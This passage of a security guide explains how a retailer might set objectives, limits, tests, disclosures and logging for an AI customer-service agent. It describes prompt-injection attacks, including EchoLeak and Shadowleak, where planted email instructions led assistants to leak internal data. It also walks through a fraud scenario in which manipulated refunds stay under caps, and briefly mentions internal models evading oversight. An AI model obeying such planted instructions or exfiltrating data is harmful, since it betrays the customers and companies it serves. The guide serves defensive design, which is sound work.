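David C endorses a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An agent reading a stranger's email could then explain the returns policy but could not open a record. After a customer logs in, the agent could open only that customer's record. If the record contains a note by somebody else, the agent is reading text from two people, and the cautious approach is to let it do only what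 both may do. The Bunq test shows why, because the customer was entitled to see the transactions but a stranger had written one of the descriptions.

The retailer's refund tool breaks this rule, because no shop would let strangers issue themselves refunds of 100 euros. The retailer relies instead on a payment system that caps refunds at 1,000 euros a day. Suppose a fraudster sends fifty false claims a day for 100 euros each. If 1 per cent of them succeed, the retailer loses 50 euros a day on average. If half of them succeed, it loses 1,000 euros a day rather than the 2,500 it would lose without the cap. The retailer can therefore state its maximum daily loss without knowing how often the fraudster will succeed.

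Human approval suits actions that are rare and costly. The employee has to see the order and payment history directly from the database, because a manipulated agent could write a misleading summary. An employee who approves three hundred requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, will probably stop reading them carefully. The retailer would do better to require approval only above the daily ceiling, where an employee might see two or three requests a week.

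### Tracking where data came from

A spending cap treats an honest request and a manipulated one alike. Some newer designs set finer limits, which depend on where the data in a request came from. The best known is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH published in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs code. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on CaMeL, describes the steps:

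1. A planning model receives the trusted user's request. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which sets out the tools to call and the data to pass between them.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. Untrusted text that comes back from a tool can't add a step to the plan.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as an order number from an email, a second, "quarantined" model reads the text and returns the value. This model has no access to tools.
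4. The interpreter keeps a label on every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the tool, the data going into it and the labels. It then allows or denies the call.

The labels are necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. If the plan is to send a document to an address that appears in an email, the attacker only has to change the address.

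CaMeL assumes that a trusted user makes the request, but the people who email the retailer are strangers, so the retailer would have to treat its own standing instructions as the request. The plan might be to read the order number in the email, fetch the order, draft a reply and send it. Suppose a malicious email causes the quarantined model to return another customer's order number. The interpreter fetches that order, but the order's label permits only the other customer to read it. The policy therefore blocks sending it to the attacker, even though the attacker has successfully manipulated the model.

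The design can't protect a judgement in the same way. If the plan relies on the quarantined model to decide whether a complaint justifies a refund, the email can still influence the answer, and a label identifying the complaint as a customer's doesn't show whether it is true. The retailer would still need its ceilings and would have to write the policies correctly, since the interpreter can enforce only the rules it is given.

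Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its work. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to groups of agents, finds it much more secure than three simpler defences, which are restricting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The paper reports a "comparatively modest utility cost", meaning that the agent completes somewhat fewer tasks. The loss could be larger for the retailer, whose agent takes its work from strangers' emails and can't always plan before reading them.

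### Targets for how often an attack succeeds

Where the model has to make the judgement itself, the retailer can set a target for how often an attacker may succeed. The target has to include the number of attempts, because an attacker who tries more often is more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 100 attempts, that chance is about 63 per cent if *p* is one in a hundred, and almost 10 per cent if *p* is one in a thousand. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the retailer would need *p* to be about one in ten thousand.

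A test with no successful attacks, such as the retailer's 500 scripted attempts, gives only an upper bound on *p*. The 95 per cent upper bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, so 300 independent trials without a success give a bound of about 1 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). An agent could pass all 300 trials and still have a *p* of 1 per cent, which would give an attacker who sends 100 emails a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. To support a claim that *p* is at most one in ten thousand, the retailer would need about 30,000 trials without a success, which is feasible with a script but not with human testers.

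Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. An adaptive attacker reads the agent's refusal and changes the message, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. A test with a fixed list of messages can't measure this, and the bound of 1 per cent applies only to messages like those on the list.

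Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than they would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which 4.7 per cent of single attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, a Claude model from 2025. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent for attackers with ten attempts and 63 per cent for those with a hundred, whereas independent attempts would have given about 38 and 99 per cent. Figures reported by VentureBeat show the same pattern for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen. One attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time and 200 attempts 78.6 per cent, but independent attempts would have given almost 100 per cent.

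This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An attacker breaks the weak ones early and may never break the strongest, so extrapolating from the average success rate of a single attempt overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed. But the retailer doesn't know whether its own agent is one of the weak cases, so it has to test that agent with as many attempts as a real attacker might make.

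### What the system cards report

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes a fixed test and an adaptive one. In the fixed test, Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, all taken from public competitions and known to have worked on several models. In the adaptive test, on coding tasks, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran this test with and without "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The adaptive figures below are for models that reason before answering.

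| Model | Fixed test: success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 | Adaptive test: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | The same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

On the fixed test, Fable 5.1 is the most robust model Anthropic has reported. Attacks on the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 per cent of the time. On the adaptive test, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, and Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, did far better than either, with attacks succeeding in 7 of 40 scenarios without probes. A company that chose its model by the fixed test alone could therefore choose one that is less robust to adaptive attacks.

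The adaptive test is harsher than most real attacks. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they mean to attack, and that they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. This is only limited reassurance for the retailer, because anyone can practise reasonably well by writing to its agent from a new address and reading the reply.

A target should specify the version of the test, because even the fixed test changes over time. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a 2.0 per cent success rate for attackers given 15 attempts against Opus 5. Two months later, Anthropic reported 4.8 per cent for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results. A target of "at most 3 per cent on Gray Swan's test" would have gone from met to missed without any change in the model.

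OpenAI's figures show a similar difference between routes. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones in OpenAI's October tests. A failure rate of nearly 3 per cent would be serious for an agent that reads thousands of emails, if many were hostile. These scores are hard to compare with Gray Swan's, which measure whether an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts.

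Such numbers go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with a new card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed the same month. The retailer can use published figures to choose which models to try, but it should set a target for its own agent. For example, the target could be that a tester with two days and 200 emails per scenario obtains an unjustified refund in no more than 2 of 40 scenarios. The retailer should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

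### EchoLeak

A flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 shows how much the choice of objective matters. The assistant can draw on a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the flaw, describes it in its title as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything.

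*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines the attack. An outsider sent an email containing instructions, and Copilot followed them, retrieved other data it could reach, and put that data into a request the outsider could observe. The attack therefore exposed the internal company content that Copilot could access. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers.

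A statistical target would have given weak protection here. If Copilot had met a target of a 1 per cent success rate for such attacks, an outsider could have sent the same email to a thousand employees and expected about ten leaks. A test based on known attacks might also have missed a new combination of steps, so Copilot could have met the target in testing while being much easier to attack in practice.

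A better objective would have been that text from outside the company can never cause Copilot to send internal data out. Microsoft could enforce this by allowing Copilot's output to trigger requests only to approved destinations. The model might still follow the email's instructions, but the attacker would receive nothing. A design like CaMeL would also prevent the leak, because its labels would not include the outsider among the data's permitted readers. The rule from Willison and Bista would also have worked, because Copilot would have had no access to internal files while reading an outsider's email. But Copilot then couldn't help an employee answer a supplier's emailed question from the contract on file.

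A narrower fix may still let data out by other routes. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, in which a phishing email led the assistant to collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and EchoLeak, which needed no click, became public the following year. Amazon closed a similar route in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. That fix works even if an attacker completely controls the model, but it blocks only that route.

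Companies that buy such a service can't always impose the limit themselves. A related flaw called Shadowleak allowed a malicious email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send data from a connected Gmail inbox to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's firewall could not have blocked it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. Customers can choose which mailboxes and folders to connect, and ask the provider which outgoing requests it permits.

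### How much usefulness do the limits cost?

One objection to limits on consequences is that companies buy agents to act on what they read. An agent that can't use a stranger's email to decide what to do may be little more useful than a web form. In the EchoLeak example, the strictest rule would stop Copilot from combining outside email with internal documents, which is much of its value. David C partly accepts the objection, suggesting that some tasks may not suit language models at all. Fixed plans are also hard to use when the right next step depends on what an email contains.

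The AgentDojo results are evidence against the strong form of the objection, because CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with a modest loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also predicts that this loss will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code. AgentDojo is still a benchmark, and a company with unusual tasks could lose more. But many limits don't interfere with ordinary work. For example, a refund cap of 100 euros doesn't affect a customer who is owed 30, nor does a ban on listing all customers affect someone who asks about one parcel.

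Model robustness may be enough for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but it is too weak to be the only protection for customers' addresses, so the limits are still needed there. The best evidence of robustness is that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder reports from Anthropic's system card. By the rule for tests without a success, the upper bound on the share of such scenarios where an attack succeeds is about 2.3 per cent, if the 129 are a fair sample of what attackers will try. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, and a retailer that uses the model through an API may not have the same safeguards. In the adaptive coding test, attacks on the same model succeeded in 27 of 40 scenarios, and in 11 even with probes.

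The retailer can measure how much each limit hinders its agent by running the agent on a month of old emails, with and without the limit, and counting how many it handles correctly. Suppose the login rule leaves one order enquiry in twelve for an employee to answer, while the refund ceilings hold up only four claims in the month. The retailer can then keep the ceilings without much discussion. The login rule takes up enough employee time that the retailer might look for an easier way for customers to log in before it considers letting the model release records again.

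## Who needs to know the objectives, and how are they told?

A security objective can be met only if the people who could break it know about it. The retailer's login rule stops the agent from releasing a customer's record, but a support employee who takes over the case can still paste an address into a reply because the caller sounded convincing. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to communicate its security objectives, but clause 6.2 doesn't list who should hear them.

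Few readers need all nine parts of an objective. For example, the retailer's sheet records that the head of finance accepts a loss of up to 7,000 euros between weekly checks. That information is of no use to customers and could help a fraudster. The retailer can decide what to tell each group based on what that group has to do.

The European standard EN 304 223 has the fullest list of duties to communicate. In it, ETSI asks organisations to tell people about threats, limits, updates and uses of data, but doesn't require anyone to pass on the objectives themselves. A customer could receive all of that and still not know what the retailer has undertaken to prevent, so the retailer has to state the objective too, in plain words.

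### Staff

Support employees need to recognise a breach and know whom to call, and one page is enough for that. It might tell them not to send an address to anyone who hasn't logged in, even if the AI agent has already drafted the reply, and to call the head of customer data if a draft contains another person's details.

Engineers need the whole sheet, especially the assumptions. An engineer who doesn't know that the refund objective depends on the payment system might save time by moving the ceiling into the system prompt, where a manipulated model can ignore it. The employees who check refunds need to know the 200-euro threshold, but they shouldn't be told which claims finance has invented to test them.

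ETSI requires organisations to include AI security in their training, tailor it to each role, and review it regularly, for example when substantial new threats emerge. The standard also recommends sharing news of threats through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters. A bulletin about a new kind of injection attack is more useful if it names the objective at risk, because readers can then tell whether it concerns their work.

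At the largest AI companies, employees may also have to judge whether their employer is keeping its public promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to tell employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents about their right to report dangers and violations. Developers can do this by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Such a developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its published safety framework, so these employees need to know what their employer has promised in it.

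### Operators who build on a model

A company that builds on someone else's model needs to know which weaknesses the developer has not fixed, so that it can decide whether the model suits the job and design around those weaknesses. Under provision 5.1.3-2 of EN 304 223, developers *shall* tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators *shall* pass the information on to end-users. The standard recommends detailed descriptions of the risks, their possible effects and what the recipient should do.

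Prompt injection is the obvious example, because no developer has a complete fix. A useful notice would tell the retailer more than that the model may make mistakes. It would explain that the model sometimes follows instructions in text that a tool returns, and give the success rate of such attacks in named tests. It would also advise the retailer to require a check outside the model before any such text can trigger a payment.

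The provision on general documentation is weaker. Under 5.2.4-1.1, developers *should* record the model's intended scope and limitations, guardrails (rules that constrain what it produces), potential failure modes, training data sources and a suggested review frequency. They *should* also make their documentation available to operators. Yet operators *shall* explain limitations and failure modes to their own users, which the retailer can't do unless it knows what they are. ETSI partly addresses this by requiring an outside developer to provide "all necessary information" for the user guidance, but the two companies may disagree about what is necessary.

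The retailer would be wise to specify in its contract what the developer must share. Besides the limitations and failure modes, it could ask for the findings of security tests and a log of changes to the model's configuration. The standard only recommends that developers share the findings and keep the log. Developers already have to notify operators of security updates. A system card may include some of the test results.

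### A one-page division of duties

Two companies that each have a sensible security plan can still leave a task undone. The simplest way to find such a task is to write all of them on one page, with a column for each company. The retailer's first draft might look like this:

| Task | Model company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights and training data | Does so, and describes how | Reviews the description before signing |
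| Report threats that remain open | Sends a notice with effects and advice | Updates its list of threats; informs staff and customers |
| Test for prompt injection | Tests the model and shares the findings | Tests the agent with its own tools |
| Change the model | Gives 30 days' notice and early access | Repeats its tests and informs users before switching |
| Limit what the tools can do | Documents how the model requests a tool | Sets permissions, the login rule and the refund ceilings |
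| Watch how the agent uses its tools | Leaves this to the retailer, which owns the tools | Leaves this to the model company, which looks for abuse |
| Receive reports of flaws | Publishes a policy for the model | Publishes a policy for the agent |
| Respond to an incident | Helps to trace the model's part in it | Switches off tools; helps the customers affected |

Monitoring the tools is the only task in the table that nobody does. Each company has a plausible reason to think the other does it.

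Suppose a fraudster finds a complaint that reliably persuades the agent, and uses it to get ten 95-euro refunds a day. Each refund is below the 100-euro limit, and the daily total of 950 euros is below the 1,000-euro ceiling. After seven days he has 6,650 euros. Finance discovers the fraud at the weekly check, though both companies had evidence of it on the first morning. The model company had received ten complaints with nearly the same wording, each followed by the model's request for a refund. The retailer had records of ten payments to new customers.

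The model company may recognise wording that attackers have used against its other customers, but it can't tell whether an order exists or whether the parcel arrived. The retailer can check both, but it can't see attacks elsewhere.

EN 304 223 permits this gap, because both companies could meet every mandatory provision on monitoring without anyone reading the logs. Operators *shall* log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs. It also recommends, but does not require, that developers and operators monitor the system's performance for changes that could affect security.

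In a better row, the retailer's head of finance would be responsible for a daily review of refunds, and its head of customer data for a review of record lookups. The model company would promise to call a named person at the retailer if it detected an attack in the retailer's traffic, and would list the checks it doesn't run. If the model company refuses to promise any monitoring, the retailer at least knows it has to do all the monitoring itself.

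### Suppliers

The retailer also depends on other companies, such as its payment provider and the firm that hosts its database. Each supplier builds and maintains one part of the protection, so it needs to know the requirement for that part and the reason behind it. The payment provider, for example, should know that its system must enforce the daily ceiling even when a request comes from the retailer's own agent. Otherwise a technician might exempt "trusted internal software" from the ceiling. The requirement and its reason belong in a schedule to the contract, which should also oblige the supplier to ask the retailer before changing the setting.

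Developers and operators also need information about their suppliers. ETSI requires them to investigate an outside provider before working with it, and recommends that they make sure it follows the standard. Operators that choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add compensating measures. They must then share the justification with end-users. This last duty is unusual, and it might discourage careless purchases more than the risk assessment does, since few companies would want to explain such a choice to their customers.

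### Customers, and people who never write in

Customers have to decide what to tell the agent, notice when something is wrong, and know how to reach an employee. Under EN 304 223, operators *shall* tell end-users what the system is suitable for, how it can fail, and how it uses and stores their data. They *shall* announce model updates in advance and explain any that matter for security. They *should* tell users which uses they prohibit.

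A long policy would help almost nobody, though it would satisfy much of this. The retailer could instead put three sentences at the foot of each reply: "An automated agent wrote this message. It will never ask for your password, and it shows order details only after you log in. If you see someone else's details, call us on this number." The second sentence puts the objective in a form the customer can use, because she then knows that any message asking for her password is fake. The retailer can put the rest on a help page.

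The recommended "actions" in provision 5.1.3-2 are a better guide to what belongs in the notice than its literal wording, which would have the retailer explain indirect prompt injection to everyone who asks about a parcel. A customer needs advice she can act on, for example to check a payment link before using it. After a fix, the retailer should likewise tell her what changed for her, such as a new login step, and whether she needs to do anything.

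The duty to announce updates is harder to meet. If the model company replaces its model without notice, the retailer learns of the change too late to warn anyone, which is another reason the division of duties includes a notice period.

The standard gives end-users more than it gives affected entities, such as a customer who has never written in but whose record the agent can open. The heading of its tenth principle covers "communication and processes" for both groups, but every duty to inform mentions only end-users. Affected entities appear once, in a recommendation that developers and operators support them during and after an incident. A woman hiding from a former partner would want to know before any incident that an agent can look up her new address, and what the agent requires before releasing it. The retailer can tell her on the page where she enters the address.

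### Regulators and the Model Report

To judge whether a company's protection is adequate and whether the company is doing what it promised, a regulator needs reasons and evidence as well as a list of measures. The EU Code of Practice, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, asks developers of the most capable models for a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages severe risks across its models, and a Model Report, which describes what it did for a particular model.

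The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model falls under these rules, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Each update to the Framework needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why, so the AI Office can see whether a company has lowered its own standard.

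The security part of the Model Report begins with the Security Goal. The developer then describes its measures, explains how they meet the goal, compares them with relevant standards, and justifies any departure from the Code's appendix. This lets an official question the developer's reasoning as well as its measures.

Developers must update the report when there are grounds to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. They must also send an update at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The AI Office receives the full text. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers may remove anything that would weaken their protection or reveal sensitive commercial information.

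The AI Office does not learn from any of this how the retailer has set up its refunds. As the European Commission notes, the chapter is for providers of models, not of AI systems, though model providers should consider the software that others may foreseeably build their models into.

### Published frameworks in California and New York

The public, including journalists, researchers and competitors, can compare what a company promises with what it does. American state laws now require such promises. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

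That version is much closer to California's law than the original was. It adopts the same revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the text.

Both laws require a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework on its website, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Both states require the framework to cover the same ten topics. These include how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or alteration by outsiders and insiders, the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model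 used inside the company evades oversight.

With each new or substantially modified model, the developer also publishes a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. It gives the intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The laws differ mainly in these respects:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
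| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to |
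| Registration | None | A statement of owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The difference between "approaches" and "handles" could matter because a company can describe its approach to guarding weights by stating only its principles, whereas a detailed account of how it handles them ought to mention actual practices. New York's office can also write rules that require further publication. But neither law sets a minimum level of security or requires the developer to name the attackers it expects to withstand, as the Code does. A reader may learn that a company encrypts its weights and limits access to them without learning whether it expects to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

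Both laws also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the retailer's customers will find nothing about refund fraud in these frameworks.

New York is preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced a dedicated unit on 17 November. The federal government may still intervene. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* covers a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three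 years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. The draft would also make large developers disclose catastrophic risks, so its sponsors do want some publication. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state laws.

### How much companies have disclosed

Researchers assessed disclosure shortly before and after SB 53 came into force. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their flagship models. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the index had added companies and changed some of its indicators. The scores also cover many topics other than security, such as training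 data and computing power, so a company could score well and still reveal little about who could steal its weights.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the retailer's problem. It documents 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of those developers may have run good tests without publishing the results, but a retailer choosing between agents can't tell them from developers that ran none.

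### How much detail should a company publish?

The argument for withholding security details is that attackers can read them too. Attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw to exploit it, and they benefit from knowing which parts of a system are monitored. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, reasoning that releasing them could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident".

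But secrecy also hides bad security. If only the company knows how it guards a model, outsiders can't find mistakes its own engineers missed, and customers have to trust its assurances. The same legislature found that not all developers were reporting enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. Following the nineteenth-century Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

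A company can resolve much of the disagreement by asking whether a measure would still work against someone who had read about it. The retailer's login rule would still work, because a fraudster who knows that the database requires a login still has no password. The retailer therefore loses nothing by announcing the rule. A filter that looks for forty suspicious phrases would fail, because the fraudster would avoid them. The retailer may reasonably keep the list secret, but no important objective should depend on it.

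Secrecy also protects some systems more than others. Anyone can probe a customer-service agent by writing to it, so hiding its instructions delays an attacker only a little. An outsider can't experiment so freely with the internal network of a company that stores model weights, so a plan of that network or a list of the staff with access would save a spy months of work.

A company can usually publish its objectives, the class of attacker it prepares for, how it tests and the overall results. It can withhold details of unrepaired flaws, alarm thresholds and exact configurations. The hardest decision is whether to publish the class of attacker. A company that admits it could not stop a major state gives that state useful information. However, a capable intelligence service probably has its own estimate, and governments and customers may badly need the admission.

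Outsiders who find a flaw need a way to report it without publishing it first. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy should say where to send reports, which systems people may test, and how soon they can expect an answer. It should also promise that the company will not take legal action against people who follow the rules. For an AI system, the policy should state whether a successful prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. Otherwise, the employee who reads the report may close it as just an odd chatbot answer.

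### Summaries, confidential reports and audits

Lawmakers have mostly settled on a compromise in which the public gets a summary, a government office gets more detail in confidence, and in some places an independent auditor checks the original documents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

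In California and New York, a developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers can see that something was removed, but they have to trust the developer's description of it. The confidential reports have a similar weakness, since the developer writes the summaries and the state office may lack the staff or the underlying data to challenge them. The reports also stay with the office unless it decides to share them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

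The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The other two states have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

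The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It may also require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies, which makes a long technical argument hard to check afterwards. An audit under the Illinois Act checks compliance with the Act's own requirements, so a developer could publish a modest framework, follow it and receive a clean report even if an attacker the framework never mentioned could still steal its weights.

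The retailer can avoid that last problem by giving its outside tester the objective instead of a checklist of measures. It could publish the number of scenarios in which the tester succeeded, send the successful messages to the model company in confidence, and release them once they no longer work.

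## What should be logged and watched once the system is running?

The retailer's heads of finance and customer data can review refunds and record lookups only if the system has recorded them, and no standard yet tells an operator exactly what to record. In a report for NIST numbered AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the difficulties that practitioners face. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and they reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

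- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: does it provide a consistent service?
- human factors: do people understand it and get good results from it?
- security: is it vulnerable to attack or misuse?
- compliance: does it follow laws and standards?
- large-scale impacts: what does it do to society?

The first signs of an attack may appear in data that isn't collected for security. Customer service would notice slow replies if the system were flooded with messages, and finance might notice high monthly refunds if an agent were manipulated. Whoever is responsible for security therefore needs figures that other departments already collect.

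Rao and colleagues found that organisations struggle with logs scattered across many systems. One refund at the retailer leaves records in the mail system, at the model company, in the customer database and at the payment provider, and each may use its own clock and numbering. Participants also complained that they lacked trusted standards. One said "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another pointed out that organisations may have no plan for handling an anomaly once they find one. These are practitioners' opinions, so they show what practitioners find difficult but not which kinds of monitoring catch attacks.

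### What the standards ask for

Logging is the only mandatory part of Principle 12 of EN 304 223, and ETSI requires it for showing compliance, investigating incidents and repairing vulnerabilities. The standard recommends analysing the logs for unwanted outputs, breaches and gradual changes, such as those that poisoned data might cause. It also recommends that developers and operators monitor the system's performance, as well as its internal states where that would help against threats. The retailer can't see inside a model that it reaches through an API, so only the model company can monitor the model's internal states.

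Under another principle, developers *shall* keep an audit trail of how they operate and manage models, datasets and prompts. This duty and the recommended log of configuration changes apply to the retailer too, because it built the agent. But ETSI doesn't specify which fields a log needs or how long to keep it, so a retailer that recorded only "refund issued" and the time could argue that it had complied.

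The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8596) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. Its Detect part has five outcomes on what to monitor: networks, the physical environment, what staff do, outside providers, and the hardware and software with their data. Six more outcomes cover how to analyze the findings.

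For organisations securing their own AI systems, Megas and colleagues propose the highest priority for two of the eleven outcomes. One is monitoring outside providers, because many organisations buy their AI from them. The other is monitoring hardware, software and data, because an AI system can start creating data and running code on its own. They propose the lowest priority for five of the six outcomes on analysis, and say only that standard practices apply to those five.

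The profile is still unfinished. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish a fuller one during the year. It held working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page has a new name because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

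NIST's other project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), is meant to adapt its catalogue of security controls to five situations, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by June and finish the series in 2027. Its January outline, which covers AI that makes predictions, lists event logging, log review and continuous monitoring as candidate controls but gives no guidance on applying them. As of 20 October, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), listed nothing newer than that outline. The volume on agents comes last in the planned order, so the retailer can't wait for it.

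### What each layer can reveal

Identity and access records cover every login, every use of a key and every change of permission. They can expose a stolen password, for example when a support employee's account opens forty records at three in the morning. The agent needs an account separate from any employee's. Megas and colleagues likewise recommend tracking AI traffic separately, so that an investigator can tell whether a person or an AI system started an action. These records won't reveal a prompt injection, because the agent uses its own valid account to do the damage. They also won't show an employee pasting customer data into a personal chatbot account at home.

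To find an injection, the retailer needs the text of the email, delivery note and policy document that the model received, and the source of each. The retailer can also use this text to spot when ten strangers have sent nearly the same complaint. The text is much less useful for detecting a plausible lie, such as the one the woman's former partner tells.

Outputs are the last place to catch a leak before it reaches a customer. The retailer can check each draft reply for addresses from other people's records, links to unfamiliar sites and passages from the system prompt. A check that looks for addresses in their usual form will miss one that the model has spelled out in words or split across two replies. It will also miss data that leaves through a tool.

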